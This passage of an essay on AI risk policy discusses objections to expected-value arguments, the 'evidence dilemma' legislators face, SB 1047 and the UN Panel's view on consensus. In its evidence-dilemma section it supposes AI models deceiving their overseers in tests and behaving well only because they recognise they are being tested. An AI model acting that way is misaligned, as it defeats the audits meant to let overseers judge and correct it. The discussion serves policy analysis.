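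Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, and says that in practice people will have to rely on the judgement of the experts who raise the concern. He adds that the point isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". That is true of the published estimates, but it means his answer to the second objection depends on numbers that, according to the first objection, are unreliable. If an estimate of 10% is only a feeling, we can't use it to show that the real probability isn't tiny.

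A better answer to Pascal's mugging is that tiny probabilities appear on both sides. A ban on AI has a very small chance of preventing an invention that would have saved people from a pandemic or an asteroid. When the probabilities are that small and nobody has evidence about them, an expected-value calculation can favor either side and isn't much use. It is more useful for risks in the range of the published forecasts and for measures whose costs and effects people can roughly estimate.

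### The evidence dilemma

Legislators have to decide before most of these arguments are settled, which is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. In an analysis that also discusses SB 1047, a California State Assembly committee quoted a similar warning that waiting could even make protection impossible if AI capabilities made a sudden leap.

Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by requiring companies to collect evidence now and deciding in advance how they will respond to it. For example, a legislature could make outside audits compulsory if models deceive their overseers in more than a certain share of tests. People who disagree about how likely that is could still agree on the response. The plan would fail if the harm came before the test results, or if models behaved well only because they recognised the tests.

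The UN Panel demands broad scientific consensus only for the findings it publishes. It isn't asking governments to wait for that level of agreement before passing a law, since it has warned that clear evidence may come too late.
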